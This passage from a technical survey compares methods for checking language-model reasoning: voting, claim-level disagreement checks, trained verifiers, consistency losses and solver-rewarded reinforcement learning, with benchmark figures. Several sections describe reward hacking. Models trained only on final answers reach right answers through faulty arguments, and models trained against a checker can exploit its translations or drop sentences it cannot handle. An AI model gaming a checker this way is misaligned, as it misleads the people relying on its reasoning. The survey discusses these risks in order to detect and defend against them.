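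Voting can lower accuracy. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, so it averages 60%. The majority of five sampled answers is right 99% of the time on the easier questions but only 16% of the time on the harder ones, for an average of 58%.

How much voting can help also depends on how much a model's answers vary. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

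Given four attempts, the same five models could solve every group, so most of their failures were lapses rather than missing abilities. Repeated sampling exposes lapses well, whereas a logical check of a single chain might miss them. However, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images. If a chain starts from the wrong number of mugs, the rest of its reasoning may still be valid. The exam is therefore weak evidence about errors in long written arguments.

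### Using the claims behind the votes

Voting uses only the chains' final answers. *Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the rest of the text to correct some of the votes. Its method, DDRG, starts with three chains and their majority answer. A language model maps the claims in each chain and looks for places where the chains disagree about the same thing. A second model then examines up to three of these disagreements without being given the chains' final answers. If it refutes a claim that the majority answer relies on, and the evidence supports another chain's answer, the first model writes one new solution. Otherwise, DDRG keeps the majority answer.

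In one question, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and another 60 leave. How many come back when all the bees still outside return? The three chains answered 90, 15 and 75, and the tie-break picked the earliest answer, 90. That chain added 30 and 60 without subtracting the 15 bees that were already back, while another calculated (30 − 15) + 60. DDRG identified this disagreement, and the new solution gave the correct answer, 75.

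Across five benchmarks, DDRG raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 72.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.2% to 66.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen, it corrected 63 wrong answers and made 29 right ones wrong, a net gain of 34 out of 4,868. With Llama, it corrected 38 and made seven wrong, a net gain of 31. These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small.

It is also unclear how much the maps contribute. On a sample of 160 questions, voting got 116 right, DDRG without the links between claims got 117, and full DDRG got 118. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model examined the disagreements. It was larger and newer than the models that wrote the chains, so some of the improvement may come from using a better model.

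Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, make a set of related answers more consistent without mapping claims or writing formulas. Their method works like this:

1. The model answers all the questions in turn.
2. A program picks one question at random and shows the model the other questions and answers in random order.
3. The model answers the chosen question again, and the new answer replaces the old one.
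4. The program repeats the second and third stages many times.

Having the model judge each claim again, given its answers to the others, is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw from a joint distribution by updating one variable at a time. In one example, the claims are about which star is the brightest. When the model is given the other answers, it can use the facts that Polaris and the North Star are the same star and that only one star can be the brightest.

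Choi and colleagues tested this on candidate answers to school maths problems. The model considered 64 candidates together, four for each of 16 problems, and had to label each one true or false.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate judged alone | 53.3% | 60.4% |
| All candidates judged once, in random order | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| Large Language Gibbs | 88.8% | 86.9% |

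A single pass through all the candidates produced most of the improvement over judging each candidate alone. Resampling added another 7 to 10 points but required many more calls. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it added 2 points for Llama and 7 for OLMo.

The method needs no labels and could be applied to the claims in a reasoning chain. However, like a logical check, it may miss false claims that are consistent with each other.

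### Verifiers that learn from labels

A process reward model is a trained verifier that scores each step of a chain. Researchers train it on chains whose steps someone has labelled right or wrong. Because the model learns from examples, it can judge things that are hard to write as formulas, such as whether a mathematician would consider an omission harmless. Its scores may be unreliable when new chains differ from the labelled ones.

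Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, note that early process reward models improved accuracy on mathematical benchmarks, but that having people label every step is prohibitively expensive. A cheaper method is to have a model continue from each step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether it follows logically. In the example of Charlie's benefit, the faulty step "Charlie is at most 15" still leads to the right answer, so it would get a good label.

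Researchers have also increasingly used general language models as verifiers, giving them instructions instead of special training. On PRMBench, one such judge did about as well as ARES overall, and it did better than ARES with the weaker of the two models tested.

Another way to avoid labelling steps is to train on whether the final answer was right. *LCoT-GV* does this with 8,000 chains from four benchmarks, half of which end in a right answer. Its neural network uses the graph of linked steps to predict whether the answer is right, but it can't identify the faulty step.

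For the two models with a full comparison, LCoT-GV's predictions were right 76.6% of the time. The published average for LCoT2Tree, a similar method that uses a language model to build its graphs, is 74.7%. Averaging LCoT2Tree's published per-benchmark scores gives 75.6%, which would reduce LCoT-GV's lead from 1.9 points to 1.0. LCoT-GV did better than LCoT2Tree on programming and science questions but worse on the other two benchmarks. On competition maths, it scored 70% and 71% for the two models, below the 74% and 76% of a classifier that used only chain length.

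The logical links also contribute less than the design suggests. When the network received only structural information, such as a step's position and its number of links, it scored 53% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the contradiction links from the full version lowered its score by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The network therefore seems to rely mostly on what the steps are about and how they are worded.

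In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use logic in a more limited way. Their method, LaaB, looks for made-up answers by combining patterns in a model's internal activity with the model's judgment of its own answer. Suppose the model answers that the museum was open. If it then judges this answer correct, the answer and the judgment are either both right or both wrong. If it judges the answer incorrect, exactly one of the two is right.

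LaaB trains on both kinds of signal and uses this rule to connect them. Mi and colleagues report that it did better than eight other methods in tests with four language models and four datasets. The rule applies to any answer that is either right or wrong, so nobody has to translate the answer into a formula. But the rule only relates an answer to one judgment about it, and doesn't test the reasoning in between.

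### Adding a penalty for inconsistency

Consistency training can use a semantic loss, a penalty that is larger when a model gives more probability to worlds that break a rule:

semantic loss = −ln P(the rule holds).

In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) train models called LoCo-LMs with a loss based on the probability that a rule is true. They calculate this probability by adding the probabilities of all possible worlds in which the rule is true, as in weighted model counting. They get the probability of each claim from the model's "yes" or "no" answer to a question such as "Is a daffodil a flower?", and treat the claims as independent.

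The rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" fails only if the daffodil is a flower and isn't mortal. If the model gives "flower" a probability of 0.9 and "mortal" 0.4, the rule fails with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and holds with probability 0.46, so the loss is −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78.

| Probability of "flower" | Probability of "mortal" | Loss from the rule alone | Loss from the rule and the fact that it is a flower |
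|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 3.22 |

The last row shows the danger of training on the rule alone. The model can reduce its loss by assigning a low probability to the claim that a daffodil is a flower, because the rule then doesn't apply. Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by adding known facts to the constraint, so that only the world in which the daffodil is both a flower and mortal satisfies it.

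They trained Macaw, the question-answering model from the BeliefBank experiments, on rules and on facts about seven animals and plants, then tested it on facts about 85. Consistency is again the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfy.

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw without further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training on the "if" facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
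| Semantic loss with the "if" facts | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary training on 75% of all the facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss with 75% of all the facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The semantic loss was most useful when the model had to work out the consequences of facts itself. Ordinary training did very badly in that case, because about 90% of the facts were negative and the model learned to reject almost everything. When most of the facts were available, ordinary training did just as well. ConCoRD was also at a disadvantage because it relied on estimated constraints, while the semantic loss used the benchmark's own rules.

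*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2024), a longer paper by the same group, combines several kinds of rule in one loss. Both papers concern answers to separate questions, so they don't show that the training would make a long reasoning chain more consistent.

The benefit may also be small when a task has few constraints. Bortolotti and colleagues added a semantic loss to classifiers on 18 tasks. With correct formulas, the average F1 score changed by at most 0.02, but it rose by 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku, where almost any mistake breaks a rule.

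Models can also learn consistency from ordinary labelled examples. Ghosh and colleagues combined facts from databases using "and", "or" and "not", and trained small models to judge whether the resulting statements were true. The training raised consistency by 14% on average, and training on simple facts also helped with complex ones the models hadn't seen. For Llama2-70B and GPT-4o, instructions in the prompt were usually enough without this training.

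### Rewarding steps that a solver accepts

Reinforcement learning can train a model on whole reasoning chains. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes solutions like the higher-reward ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model may learn to produce correct answers without learning to justify them.

Chen and colleagues show how large this difference can be. In their method, PRoSFI, the model writes each step both in ordinary language and as a short record of the formal conclusion, the rule used and the earlier claims it depends on. A prover checks whether each conclusion follows from those claims. The solution gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, and 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct.

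They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 769 logic puzzles and had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge whether its reasoning was sound. These are the results for the hardest set of puzzles in the benchmark and for an extra set, which was harder still:

| Training | Right answers, hard set | Right and sound, hard set | Right answers, extra set | Right and sound, extra set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
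| Reward for verified steps (PRoSFI) | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model got 46% of the hard puzzles right and reasoned soundly on 9%. Training that rewarded only the final answer doubled its accuracy but left most of its arguments faulty. Each puzzle's answer is either true or false, so a faulty argument has a good chance of reaching the right answer.

The soundness figures come from a language model judge, which may be more likely to approve PRoSFI's steps because they are tidy. But the judge wasn't part of the training reward, so its figures are better evidence than the prover's pass rate. Chen and colleagues also used problems already written in formal language, which avoids the translation errors that cause many problems for checkers of ordinary text.

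The method in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, called SPRING, also rewards progress. A model that earned a reward for every valid step could collect it by restating what it already knew. SPRING therefore counts a step as novel only if it follows from the problem's clues but not from the earlier steps and the general rules of the puzzle. The reward is

base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × process,

where

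- base = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy
- process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × agreement with the final answer − 0.15 × contradictions.

"Parsed" is 1 if a program can read the output, and "format" is 1 if the layout is right. If each of the other terms ranges from 0 to 1, a readable solution with a wrong answer and perfect reasoning gets 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.60. One with the right answer and the worst possible reasoning gets 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so the answer still counts for more than the reasoning.

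The table compares SPRING with the best version trained only on answers. ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles, and Knights and Knaves consists of puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

| Model | ZebraLogic | AR-LSAT | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% → 54.0% | 35.7% → 47.0% | 73.6% → 85.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% → 73.7% | 66.5% → 72.2% | 76.6% → 88.7% |
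| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% → 55.7% | 29.1% → 34.3% | 81.4% → 89.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% → 77.9% | 67.3% → 73.9% | 77.1% → 93.1% |

Penalising contradictions wasn't enough by itself. A reward that only punishes mistakes gives the model little guidance about what to write instead. On ZebraLogic, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 73.7% with the full reward, 61.4% without the novelty term, and 66.1% without either the novelty term or the contradiction penalty. The version without the novelty term averaged 49 steps and 6.8 contradictions per 100 steps in its failed solutions, compared with 9 steps and 0.5 contradictions per 100 steps for the full version.

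SPRING has a weakness that PRoSFI avoids. The model being trained also translates the clues, and the solver checks the model's steps against that translation. SPRING withholds the process reward if the translated clues conflict or don't lead to a single answer, but a mistranslation can pass both tests, and so can a translation that already includes the model's intended answer.

### How the approaches compare

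| | Logical check | Voting | Trained verifier | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | None to run, some to calibrate | None | Labelled steps or answers | Known facts and rules, or problems with known answers |
| Calls per question | Often several per step | One for each chain | One per chain or per step | None beyond the chain itself |
| Locates the error | Yes | No | Only if it scores steps | No |
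| Explains the error | Lists the conflicting claims or the missing support | No | Usually only a score | No |
| New domains | Needs sources and a translator that can handle them | Works wherever a program can match answers | May need new labels | The benefit may not carry over |
| If a model trains against it | Exploits translations and added premises | Repeats the same answer every time | Exploits the verifier's blind spots | No longer provides independent evidence |

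The last row matters because any score can become a training target. A model trained to agree with its own majority would gain nothing from voting afterwards, because its chains would all make the same mistakes. A model trained to pass a logical check could learn to avoid sentences the checker can't handle. VeriCoT reports a similar effect without training, where models repaired their chains by deleting such sentences.

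Wording cannot cause a solver to accept an invalid formula, as it can with a neural verifier, but the model can still influence the formulas the solver receives. The best protection is to keep the premises out of the model's control, as PRoSFI does, and to evaluate the result with a different checker from the one used in training.

### Unequal costs and older models

DDRG starts from the same three chains as the vote it tries to improve, then makes further model calls. If mapping each chain takes one call and comparing the maps takes another, a question with three disagreements and a new solution needs eight extra calls. A fairer comparison would give voting the same amount of computation, which might allow several more chains. The published results show that the extra checking can correct some errors left by a three-chain vote, but they don't show that it is a better use of computation than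 a larger vote.

The same caution applies to Large Language Gibbs, which queries the model repeatedly about each claim, while the single pass queries it once. The comparison with Draft-and-Prune is closer, because voting over the same number of translations levelled off far below it, and more votes would probably not have closed the gap. But Draft-and-Prune also wrote a plan for each translation, so the comparison still isn't exactly equal.

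Consistency training requires most of its computation before anyone uses the model. Chen and colleagues' training runs took about 14 hours on eight GPUs. After training, the outcome-only and solver-rewarded models each write one chain per question, so extra calls don't distort the comparison between them.

Most of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. Macaw has 770 million parameters, and the tests of DDRG, PRoSFI, SPRING and Large Language Gibbs used models with 1.7 to 32 billion. *Humanity's First Exam* tested leading models from 2026, but it didn't test any of these remedies.

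Some of the improvements shrink as models get better. SPRING added 15 points on ZebraLogic for Qwen3-1.7B and 7 for Qwen3-8B, and Kimi-K2.5 gained nothing from Draft-and-Prune. But SPRING's largest gain on Knights and Knaves was for Qwen3-8B. Current models make fewer errors on such benchmarks, so the case for a logical check depends increasingly on whether people need to trust the reasoning as well as the answer.

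### The best case for each approach

Voting is hard to beat when answers are short and errors are mostly random. It works with any model, needs no sources and adds no errors from translating text into logic. A logical check can easily do worse. On SARA, for example, VeriCoT passed only 15% of chains, although 80% of chains reached the right answer.

A trained verifier makes the most sense when there are many similar chains, such as solutions to school maths problems. It can learn which shortcuts are acceptable and which usually hide a mistake. VeriCoT, by contrast, has to find an explicit premise for every shortcut.

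Consistency training suits cases where the same rules apply to many questions, because once the model has learned the rules, it can answer without a solver. It also helps any later checker, since a model trained as in PRoSFI writes steps that are much easier to verify. The main drawback is that training reduces errors without identifying the ones that remain.

The case for a logical check is strongest when someone has to act on the reasoning and the relevant rules are written down. An official who turns down Charlie's application needs to know which rule Charlie fails to meet, and a vote of nine chains to one doesn't identify it. Chen and colleagues also found that most of the right answers from the model trained only on answers lacked sound reasoning, and that sampling more chains and taking a vote didn't improve this.

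### Combining them

A simple hybrid method samples several chains, returns one that passes the logical check, and takes a vote if none passes. Chen and colleagues took this rule from an earlier method, Don't Trust: Verify. With PRoSFI, the share of sound solutions kept rising as they sampled more chains.

The rule works only if the check separates right chains from wrong ones. In the earlier example, five independent chains are each right 60% of the time. If the check passes 40% of the right chains and 5% of the wrong ones, at least one chain passes in 78% of cases, and a chain that passes is right 92% of the time. Including the cases that go to a vote, the hybrid is right about 82% of the time, compared with 68% for voting alone. If the check passed 40% of both kinds, the hybrid would usually pick a chain at random, and its accuracy would be 61%.

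A less drastic method lets every chain vote but gives more weight to those that pass. For independent votes on a yes-or-no question, the best weight is the log odds that the chain is right. VeriCoT's results on ProofWriter (94% right among chains that passed, 61% among those that failed) give weights of 2.75 and 0.45, so one passing chain would count as much as about six failing ones. On BioASQ, where the two rates were nearly equal, a passing chain would count only 1.2 times as much as a failing one.

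Voting can also come before the logic check. The checker can start with the claims on which sampled chains disagree, as DDRG does, and do little checking when the chains agree on every important claim. This saves calls but misses errors that all the chains share, so the checker should still test some of the claims on which they agree.

A process reward model can supply step scores for a probabilistic check as long as it judges whether each step follows from the premises it receives, not whether the chain will reach the right answer. Otherwise, a method like ARES would count earlier errors twice.

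### Choosing an approach

Someone who needs only a short answer should start with voting and increase the number of chains until accuracy on a test set stops improving. If the chains agree on wrong answers, more votes won't help, and the next thing to try is a different model or a check against outside sources.

If thousands of labelled chains already exist and new ones will be similar, a trained verifier is probably the way to find suspicious steps with the least effort. If there are few labels but the sources are explicit, such as a statute, a timetable or a set of eligibility rules, a logical check is the better choice. It should start with the claims on which the answer depends, because translating a whole chain takes a lot of work and often fails.

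Consistency training is worth considering only for those who can train the model and have reliable rules or answers to train it on. They should set aside a second checker not used in training and some chains for people to read. If the training score rises but the second checker and the readers find as many faults as before, the model has learned to satisfy the checker used in training rather than to reason better.
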